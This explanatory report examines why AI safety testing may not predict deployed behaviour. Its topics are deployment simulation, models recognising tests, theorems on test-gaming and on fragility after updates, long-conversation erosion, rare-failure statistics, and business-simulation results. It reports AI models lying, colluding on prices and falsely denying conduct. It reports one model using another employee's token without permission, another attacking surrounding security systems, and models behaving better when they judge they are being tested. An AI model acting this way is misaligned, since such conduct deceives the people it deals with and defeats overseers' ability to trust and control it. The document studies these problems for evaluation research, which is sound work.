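The method avoids some weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks. Testers don't have to guess which prompts will cause trouble, and the result is a rate per reply in normal use, unlike a flattery or refusal score. The model also classified the conversations as tests about as rarely as it did actual traffic.

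Williams and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment, help with self-harm, or encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine concern signs that the model suspects a test and dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing facts, misreporting what a tool returned, or claiming to have finished work it has not done. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and the sample left out business customers, developers' applications and any conversation with an attached file.

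### How accurate the forecasts were

The launches of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates, one for each category and launch. On a logarithmic scale, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

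A logarithmic scale suits these data because the rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000, and a tenfold error is serious at either end. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the actual rates. The paper's simulated rates for GPT-5.4 correlate with the actual rates at about 0.88, but the previous model's rates correlate with them almost as well, at about 0.87, without any simulation. The high correlation is therefore poor evidence that the simulation can predict how rates change from one model to the next.

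Forecasting the direction of changes is a better test. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave and that the company uses in its launch decisions. They compared the two on nine categories of forbidden content over the three launches, which gives 27 cases. In 13 of these, the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

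When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, for example, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. The simulation correctly predicted this fall, but the share of unsafe replies to the difficult prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. A developer who relied on the difficult prompts would have expected a more dangerous model. Prompts chosen because an older model handled them badly evidently may not represent what users ask the new one.

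Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so the test could not register a change, although the actual rate rose and fell several times over. The simulation's single miss was sexual content under GPT-5.2, which rose from 53.0 to 88.7 when both methods predicted a fall. If small changes are also counted, the simulation's lead shrinks, with 20 of 27 directions correct against 16 for the difficult prompts.

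Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. Williams and colleagues registered one set before the release, then improved the method and registered a second set after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. They analysed the two earlier launches in retrospect. In the blind test, four of the nine categories changed by a large amount. Forecasts from the simulation were right on all four, and those from the difficult prompts were right on two. This result points the same way, but the sample is small.

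### A simpler forecast and a 21-fold error

The difficult prompts were a weak rival. A stronger one is the assumption that nothing will change, so that the forecast for the new model is simply the rate of the old one. Before the GPT-5.4 results were in, Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would beat this assumption on average across the 20 categories. They scored each forecast p by

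loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where N is the number of replies that the grader checked after release and K is the number it found to be bad. The loss is small when the forecast made the actual count likely. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was no lower (p = 0.66).

The rates below are per 100,000 replies and show why the average came out this way.

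| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which is the kind of warning a developer needs. It also forecast that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common. These two results almost cancel out in the average, and the error on calculator hacking helps make the average unfavourable to the simulation.

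In nine of the 20 categories, the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, so the old rate was hard to improve on as a forecast. The simulation came closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories with larger changes. It therefore did better where accuracy matters most, but a developer learns only after release which behaviours will change a lot. Before release, the developer has to decide whether a forecast change reflects the new model or an error in the simulation.

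The worst case was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Someone relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, which gives r(X → X). If the replay reproduced the product faithfully, this rate would equal the actual one. It did not for the categories with the largest errors, so those errors came mainly from the replay rather than from changes in what users asked. The team had generated the replies with different software from the product's, and has since removed that difference. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor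 of about 2.5 with a faithful replay. This diagnosis is reasonable, but only forecasts for later models can confirm that the errors have shrunk.

The automated audit did better on calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have uncovered it before that release. This is a retrospective result for one relatively common behaviour, so we can infer little from it about the audit's chance of catching the next one.

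Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools, with access to the original record and a copy of the code from that time. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used the coding agent Codex. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often in replayed sessions as in real ones. These checks are evidence that the replays are realistic, but they do not test whether replays can forecast a new agent's behaviour.

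### Forecasts by outsiders

Only developers hold recent private conversations, so a regulator or academic who wants to repeat the exercise needs another source. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, and compared the results with OpenAI's private measurements.

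Forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. The comparison with 0.91 is inexact because Sheahan and Carroll used five models and 19 categories. For the three launches shared with the main study, Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat also identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing.

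This is better than one might expect from conversations held with much older models in 2023 and 2024. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The sample's weakness shows in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, where Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. An outside auditor could therefore use public conversations to roughly estimate ordinary chat failures, but hardly to judge an agent.

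### The reach of a forecast

A deployment simulation forecasts how often a model's next reply in a conversation will be bad shortly after release. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with the actual rates from the 7th to the 21st day after release. A developer could use the same method to repeat the measurement months later, but the published comparison covers only those two weeks.

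Earlier results give reason to doubt that the rates would hold for a year. When Williams and colleagues tracked the earlier models week by week, the typical variation during one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. OpenAI revised system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, which may account for some of the variation. The cause makes little difference to users, because they use the product as it is that week.

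The forecast and the later check use the same grader, so both will miss any kind of deception that the grader fails to detect, and the forecast will still look accurate. The method will also miss very rare failures, since OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

Replaying one reply at a time leaves out how a user and a model influence each other over a long exchange. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That may well hold for forbidden content, which a single request can elicit, but it is less obvious for emotional reliance, which covers replies that encourage harmful dependency on the model. The actual rate of these replies was three times the forecast, though Williams and colleagues do not attribute this error to the length of the exchange.

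Even a perfect forecast for that category would only count replies, without measuring how many people became dependent, for how long, or how it harmed them. The medical trial gives an idea of how much can happen after the reply. A flawless replay of the participants' conversations would have shown at best the models' 64% accuracy, but the people using the models identified the right condition only 34% of the time.

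## Why a tested system can behave differently later

A claim about a system's safety over months or years assumes that the system will keep behaving as it did in testing, so a forecast for the first weeks after release is not enough to support it. That assumption can fail in at least three ways: the model may recognise tests and behave differently in real work, its developer may update it, or a long conversation or task may lead it into behaviour that never appears in short tests.

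### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with three monitors. The first, a separate copy of the model, received complete transcripts and classified each as real use or a test. The second searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for explicit remarks that it was undergoing an alignment test. The third looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how somebody will oversee or grade the work.

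| Material | Labelled as a test | Explicit remark about an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100.00% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

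Scheming means pursuing hidden aims against the developer's wishes, and reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the task as intended. In every group of ordinary tests, including two private benchmarks, the copy labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records as tests. It seems to have relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When it mislabelled real conversations, the users were mostly trying out the model informally or asking for help with school assignments.

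Suppose a hypothetical model misbehaved only when it judged a conversation to be real. If it were as accurate as this copy, it could misbehave in about 95% of real conversations but in no more than about 1% of test items, and its benchmark record would be nearly clean however many items the benchmark had. However, a model that can identify a test when asked doesn't always consider the question unprompted. On the mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight or grading in fewer than 2% of cases.

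Models other than GPT-5.2 can also recognize tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The benchmark measures the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. This chance ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across the models. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

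These numbers depend a good deal on what researchers ask. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind some programming tasks, it called almost none of them tests, but when they asked about the origin of the same tasks, it called about nine in ten of them tests. The numbers also depend on which model wrote the replies. In one comparison, every model rated genuine conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more natural than those with other models, and the writer's identity accounted for 11% of the variation in scores.

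Traces of the model that wrote a conversation also complicate deployment simulation, because the old model's replies remain in the conversation. Li and colleagues found that these traces persisted even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages. The problem is probably smaller for OpenAI, which replayed conversations from its own closely related models, but an outside auditor may have only another company's conversations.

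Developers report similar findings in their system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Opus 4.6 mentioned testing in 2.3% of the institute's interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked directly about a single interaction, Opus 4.6 identified it as a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. A tester who counted only the mentions would have concluded that awareness of testing had fallen.

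Another outside tester, Apollo Research, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because early versions of the model so often talked openly about being tested. Apollo had found no serious misalignment but did not think its results were evidence either way. In later system cards, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voices suspicions of being tested significantly more often than prior models, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes Claude Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness as significant.

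### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two studies that suggest this. Sheshadri and colleagues compared how readily models complied when they thought their answers were being observed and when they didn't. The difference, called the compliance gap, exceeded 1% in only five of 25 models. Knecht and colleagues found that a model's explicit remarks about testing had limited effect on its behaviour.

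But a model's remarks about being tested are a poor guide to whether it recognizes a test, as the institute's results for Opus 4.6 illustrate. Anthropic therefore tried to alter the recognition itself. It recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other an ordinary conversation. It used the difference between the two recordings as a rough representation of "this is a test" and weakened that representation while the model worked. As a control, it also weakened unrelated contrasts, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

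One of the four test-related contrasts made misaligned behaviour moderately more common in Anthropic's automated audit, in which another model probes Opus 4.6 in many invented scenarios. Most of the increase was in helping users with harmful projects and following harmful instructions from a developer. With this contrast, Opus 4.6 behaved worse than Opus 4.5 normally does, but better than the older Sonnet 4.5. Misconduct stayed near zero in separate tests for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, and so did sycophancy.

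Anthropic offers two interpretations of the increase, and the experiment can't show which is correct. Opus 4.6 may help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be one way the model notices a malicious request, in which case the same suspicion would also protect real users.

The reassuring results are also weaker than they look. In the blackmail scenario, weakening the contrast nearly eliminated explicit remarks about testing, but Anthropic still found internal signs fairly often that the model recognized the test. The low rate of blackmail therefore comes partly from cases with those signs. Anthropic concludes from these experiments and from observations of pilot use that evaluation awareness is not hiding important problems in Opus 4.6.

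Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it has noticed that its actions have no consequences. In the Opus 4.6 audit, the model tended to delete files about shutting down AI systems. According to an assessment that Anthropic considers largely fair, the model may have thought the files were fake. Bad results can therefore mislead too, which somewhat weakens the case for trusting them more than good ones.

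### A theorem about finite tests

In February 2026, a theorem gave this problem a precise form. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, writes θ for a complete account of a model's aims, one that determines its behaviour in every possible situation. A model with aims θ chooses its actions by

π_θ(a | h, z)

which is the probability of action a after a history h of earlier exchanges, given a signal z. The signal can be anything the model perceives that is statistically related to whether a test is under way. An exam-style question would qualify, and the signal need not be reliable.

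P_θ is the distribution of results that a set of tests would produce if θ were the correct account of the system's aims. Santos-Grueiro calls θ verifiable if no other account θ′ would produce the same distribution (P_θ′ = P_θ). The theorem is that finite tests cannot in general verify any one account. It assumes that testers see only behaviour, that the model's behaviour can depend on z, and that the possible models include some that behave well under test and differently elsewhere.

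A model that always refuses to help with fraud and one that refuses only when the request looks like a benchmark item will both get full marks on the benchmark. Adding more items of the same kind won't separate them, because the second model will recognise those too. A test in a new format might separate them, but a third model could recognise that format as well.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, as an example. It complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation, but behaved differently when the context only implied one. The example required no unusual capabilities, and such behaviour need not involve an intention to deceive, because the theorem applies equally to a model that has only overfitted to the format of its tests.

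The theorem sets a higher standard than a safety certificate needs. A certificate has to bound the rate of a stated harm, so it doesn't matter whether testers can distinguish two models that are both harmless in practice. The assumption about z also may not hold. If testers draw their material from real use and the model cannot tell the difference, z carries no information about the test, and the model cannot misbehave only with real users. The replayed conversations in OpenAI's study come fairly close to this for chat. Even then, the evidence covers only situations like those in the sample.

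Santos-Grueiro accepts that behavioural tests can expose failures and support limited claims about the conditions they cover. He argues that testers need information from inside the model to support broader claims. Anthropic tried to get such information in an experiment on Opus 4.6, but the experiment removed only part of the model's recognition that it was being tested.

### Updates and hidden fragility

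A model that behaves identically in and out of tests may still behave differently after further training. Companies adapt models to particular tasks, developers revise them periodically, and some systems adjust their own weights during use. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved that no test of a model's inputs and outputs before an update can establish that it will remain aligned afterwards, even if testers can ask unlimited questions.

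They start from a set O of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a question and an answer that the model must not give, such as usable instructions in reply to a question about making a bomb. A model is statically aligned if it gives none of the forbidden answers. An update then changes the model's weights w by one step of training on a dataset V:

w₊ = w − α∇L(w; V)

L measures the model's error on V, ∇L shows how the error changes with each weight, and α sets the size of the step. Bakman and colleagues call a model robust if it still gives no forbidden answer after a step of any size. Their theorem states that static alignment does not imply robustness, whatever O and V contain. The new training data can be harmless and unrelated to the forbidden answers.

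The reason is that different weights can compute the same function. Take a network with two layers, which multiplies its input first by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂. For any invertible matrix A,

W₂W₁ = (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁)

A linear network with layers W₁ and W₂ gives the same answer to every question as one with layers A⁻¹W₁ and W₂A, because A and its inverse cancel. But training adjusts each layer separately, and A does not cancel in those adjustments, so the same further training can make the two networks answer differently.

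Two networks whose layers are single numbers can show the effect. The first has W₁ = 1 and W₂ = 1, and the second has W₁ = 0.1 and W₂ = 10, so both multiply their input by 1. Suppose each trains for one step on the same example, in which an input of 1 should produce 2, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of α = 0.1. In the first network, both weights move to 1.1, and the output rises from 1 to 1.21. In the second, W₁ rises to 1.1 while W₂ hardly moves, and the output rises to about 11.

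This toy case shows only that identical networks can respond differently to the same training step. Bakman and colleagues prove the stronger result that some networks avoid a given forbidden answer before the step and produce it afterwards. They also prove that the number of forbidden answers hidden in this way can grow in proportion to the network's number of hidden units, the internal elements between input and output. Larger models therefore have more room for hidden misbehaviour.

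Bakman and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in language models, using tests of privacy, jailbreak resistance and honesty. Some models passed the standard tests but failed badly after one step of training on harmless data, while others that had looked just as good stayed aligned. However, the researchers had trained the first group to fail in this way.

Both theorems show that failure is possible, but neither gives the probability that ordinary training will produce a model that games its tests or one that a harmless update will corrupt. The definition of robustness is also demanding, because it covers steps of any size. With a step a hundred times smaller, the second toy network would have moved only from 1 to 1.1. Bakman and colleagues answer that a large step may make a model less useful but shouldn't teach it to do what it previously avoided. That is a fair demand, but developers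 can choose small steps.

Experiments on models that nobody designed to be fragile are better evidence of how common fragility is. Bakman and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues (2024), who found that training on a few adversarial examples could easily erase a model's safety features. Later experiments found some deterioration after training on harmless data, especially when the data were unlike what the model had seen before. Hu and colleagues (2025) found that models could recover information that earlier training had removed. These findings show that milder fragility occurs in ordinary models, but not how often the updates that developers release cause it.

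The theorem rules out carrying the old result over to the updated model, but a developer can still test the new model. Anthropic reassesses its models with each release, and its risk rating can get worse. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It previously rated the risk as very low, but incidents in cybersecurity evaluations made it less certain.

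Retesting is harder when the developer does not control the update, such as when a customer trains a copy on its own data or a system learns from each user. A tester with access to the weights could apply typical updates to a copy and test the results, which would at least cover expected changes. The tester would also need the right tests. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after testing that included no specific evaluation for sycophancy.

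### Long conversations

A language model's behaviour can change even if its weights stay fixed. The model bases each reply on all the text in its context, including its own earlier replies, so by the hundredth message its input is very different from a benchmark's single prompt. Some attackers exploit this by inventing a history in which the model has already cooperated with a harmful request, then asking it to continue. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was still vulnerable to this attack, though slightly less than Opus 4.5.

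A model's behavior can also change gradually within a real conversation. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic had Opus 4.5 examine a large sample of conversations from the Claude website and app. One recurring problem was "ethical boundary erosion", in which a user persuades Claude over a long conversation to do what it would have refused at the start. Anthropic found this far more common than Claude producing unacceptable material in the first few turns. A benchmark of single prompts would miss most such failures.

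The sample contained only conversations that users had rated or that automatic filters had flagged, so it doesn't show how often erosion happens in general. The cause is also unclear, because a long conversation gives a determined user more attempts, and some would succeed even if the model's resistance never weakened. Extra simulated turns did not improve OpenAI's forecasts, but that finding concerns average rates, so serious erosion could still occur in a few very long conversations.

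A model may also recognise that a long conversation is a test. To train Opus 4.6 out of escalating flattery, Anthropic gave it long, ready-made conversations that grew more and more emotional. In one, the model stopped and admitted that it had been presenting invented experiences as its own. Anthropic wanted this behaviour, but the model had just considered in its reasoning whether the conversation was a test, so this case doesn't show whether it would have stopped with a real user.

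### A simulated year of running a vending business

The most detailed evidence on long tasks comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. In its simulation Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, manages stock, sets prices and deals with customers. Its score is its bank balance at the end. In another version, Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

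According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, one run of the simulation takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Opus 4.6 can take in only about a million tokens at once through Anthropic's developer interface. The simulation therefore has its own system for managing what the model sees at any one time, and the test measures the model and this system together.

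Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017.59, well above the previous record of $5,478.20, held by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs also noticed that Opus 4.6 colluded on prices, lied to suppliers about exclusive deals and took advantage of a desperate competitor. After promising a customer a $3.50 refund, it wavered over whether to pay, at one point favouring not paying because "every dollar matters". Futurism reports that it deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later.

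Anthropic published these findings in the same system card as its favourable safety results. It considered Opus 4.6 as well aligned as any leading model on most measures, and in the automated audit the model deceived users about as often as Opus 4.5 did. The audit consisted of about 2,400 investigations, each with at most a few dozen separate conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot use the averages to reliably distinguish erratic behaviour from a coherent trend. In its summary of the card, it also warned that the model was more willing than earlier ones to manipulate or deceive others when told to pursue a single narrow goal.

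The main reason for caution about the simulation is its prompt, which tells the model that Andon Labs will judge it solely by its bank balance and expects it to "do what it takes to maximize profits". Anthropic isn't certain how much this wording contributed to the model's lies, but advises developers to be careful with similar prompts. A short test with the same wording might have produced the same lies. The audit and the simulation differ in instructions, setting and the presence of competitors as well as in length, so comparing them cannot show that length was the cause.

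Opus 4.6 may have taken the business for a game, in which a well-behaved model might bluff as honest people do when they play Diplomacy. If that makes its conduct there weaker evidence, the same applies to its good results on safety tests, because models recognise most of those too. Anthropic's staff also saw Opus 4.6 act without permission during real work. When asked to submit a code change for which it lacked the necessary login, it found another employee's access token and used that instead of asking. Anthropic monitored about 10% of the model's actions in internal programming work and found occasional incidents of this kind, but no sign of anything worse.

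The incidents don't establish drift, a gradual change in goals or conduct, either. A model that misbehaved at a constant rate of once in 1,000 messages would produce three to six incidents in a run of this length. To show drift, a tester would have to present equivalent decisions early and late in the year, such as two similar refund claims, and compare the model's conduct across many runs. Anthropic's account lists incidents but doesn't compare the early months with the late ones. A short test could not have revealed the model's false denial, though, because it concerned events from several months earlier.

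### Results for later models

The safety tests and the simulation rank models differently, which suggests that they don't measure the same tendency. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as calling Mythos Preview its best-aligned model "by a significant margin". Anthropic later placed Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview and about level with Claude Opus 4.8. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive and power-seeking behaviour from Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but not from Opus 4.8. The only misconduct it reports from Opus 4.8 is price-fixing, which was less than in earlier models.

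Opus 4.8 ran the business for a simulated year, and Andon Labs found no instances of the deception it had seen before. This is also the best evidence here that long tasks do not inevitably make a model's conduct worse. The improvement did not carry over to the next model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

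Claude Opus 5 followed in July 2026. According to TechFeed, Anthropic announced that it had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. In the vending simulation, however, it invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. TechRepublic rightly adds that this doesn't prove Opus 5 would do the same in a live business. Other companies' models schemed too. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

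Opus 5 ended its solo runs with an average of $11,181.87, the highest balance on the leaderboard, whereas the better-behaved Opus 4.8 had earned less than its predecessors. It is unclear whether Opus 5's misconduct caused its higher earnings. But the benchmark scores only money, so a company that used it to choose a purchasing agent would have picked Opus 5, the model that invented bids.

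## Rare failures and the number of tests needed to exclude them

Even if a benchmark measures the right property, the model behaves the same way in tests and in use, and nobody changes the model after testing, a tester must still show that serious failures are rare enough. A finite number of tests without a failure provides only limited evidence of this.

### Three divided by the number of tests

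If a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean tests, the tester can work out how large p could be before such a run became implausible. By convention, that means a chance below 5%, so the upper bound on p is the value at which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

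p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* explained it to doctors. If a surgeon performs a new operation on 100 patients and none of them dies, the death rate could still be as high as 3%. A higher rate would have produced at least one death in more than 95% of such series of 100 operations, but the true rate may be far below 3%.

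The figures below apply the rule to a service that holds a billion conversations a day.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean tests needed | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

Excluding a failure rate above 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million tests with no failures, which is as many conversations as the service holds in 43 minutes. At exactly that rate, the service would still fail 100 times a day. This would hardly matter if the failures were flattering replies, but it would be unacceptable if they were usable instructions for a weapon.

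Even a system ten times safer than required has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30 million tests. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs 47 million tests instead of 30 million.

A large developer could probably generate 30 million short replies, but OpenAI's deployment simulation, which replayed real conversations with new models, used about 1.3 million. Tests of agents are smaller because each task takes many steps. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If none had been flagged, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 1 in 18,000. But the model received some flags for serious misaligned behaviour, roughly half as many as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

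A result of zero failures is hard to interpret without the number of tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a trial that used the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark as bait, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In another trial, Astra never tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had just blocked one of its commands. The announcement doesn't give the number of tests. With 100 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3%, and with 10,000 it would be 0.03%.

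The improvement over Sol is still convincing. If Astra had Sol's 56% tendency, the chance of even ten clean tests in a row would be only about 0.03%. A few tests can show a large difference between two models, but showing that one model's failure rate is small takes many. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report failure rates without confidence intervals.

### Risk over a year

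A long-run claim must also cover repeated exposure. If a system has a serious failure on any given day with probability p, and the days are independent, its chance of getting through T days without one is

S = (1 − p)ᵀ

A system that is safe on 99.9% of days has a probability of 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%, of getting through a year without a failure. The probability falls to 33% over three years and to under 3% over ten.

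To have a 99% chance of going a year without a failure, the system may fail on at most one day in about 36,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about 109,000 days without a failure, or nearly 300 years. A tester could instead run 109,000 copies for one day each, but this only works if the system is no more likely to fail on its 300th day than on its first. Long conversations, accumulated memory and updates all make that doubtful, and a one-day test would never include a system with 300 days of history.

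The formula can also be too pessimistic. If failures cluster, for instance in the week after a faulty update, more years will have no failures at the same average rate. The bad years will be worse, however, because every copy of the model has the same fault at once. An insurer would worry more about clustered failures than scattered ones at the same average rate.

### When thirty million tests count for less

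The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent draws from the conditions of use. Benchmarks often violate both parts of this assumption.

Test-makers who need many prompts usually write some templates and generate variants. The variants of one template tend to pass or fail together, so each extra variant adds little information. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size,

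n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 3,000 templates, 10,000 variants of each and a correlation of only 0.1, the 30 million tests are worth about 30,000. The upper bound is then roughly 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10 million.

The tests must also resemble real use. According to Yu and colleagues, 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed cover only predefined risks with predetermined triggers, and just two test for risks nobody has anticipated. Passing tests for known risks, however many, puts no bound on the other risks. Attackers are another problem because they don't choose their inputs at random. If one prompt in 10 million gets past a model's safeguards, an ordinary user will almost never type it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and share it.

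Grading errors also weaken the bound on the failure rate. If a grader detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If the grader also raises a false alarm on one reply in 10,000, then 30 million harmless replies produce 3,000 alarms, which someone has to check before reporting no failures.

The bound applies only to the version tested, and only if that version does not recognise tests and behave better during them.

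### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Researchers have tried to avoid these enormous samples by extrapolating from smaller ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, exploit the fact that a prompt which has never produced a harmful answer may still be close to doing so. Their method works as follows:

1. For each prompt in a sample, the tester estimates the probability p that the model gives the harmful answer, for instance by having it respond many times or by computing the probability it assigns to that answer.
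2. The tester ranks the prompts by p and looks only at the most dangerous ones.
3. The theory of extreme values, which engineers also use to predict rare floods, suggests how the worst case grows with the size of the sample. Here, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts should shrink −ln p for the worst prompt by a constant factor.
4. The tester estimates this factor from the sample and extends the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

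Suppose the worst of 1,000 prompts produces the harmful answer with probability p of one in a million per attempt, and that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the worst prompt by 0.63. At 1,000 prompts, −ln p is 13.8. Three tenfold increases reduce it to about 3.5, so the worst of a million prompts would produce the harmful answer in about 3% of attempts. A small test would have found no harmful answers, even though the worst prompt in real use is dangerous.

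Jones and colleagues forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. Their forecasts of the risk from the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the actual result 86% of the time. This is impressive for so large an extrapolation, but a developer would need a wide safety margin. If a similar error applied to a forecast of 100 failures a day, the true number could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000, and about one forecast in seven would be further off.

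Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied even rarer events, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. One of their methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely and corrects for oversampling them. It beat both plain sampling and a method that extrapolates from the model's internal activity. However, they used very small models and defined the event as the appearance of a single token, so they could find the true probabilities by brute force, with about four billion samples. This would be impractical for a commercial model and a complicated harm.

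Both approaches can miss a failure that depends on a specific trigger. If a model misbehaves only after a certain date, it will behave normally on every prompt that doesn't suggest the date has passed, and a sample of those prompts will contain no sign of the failure.

### Fewer failures and more harm

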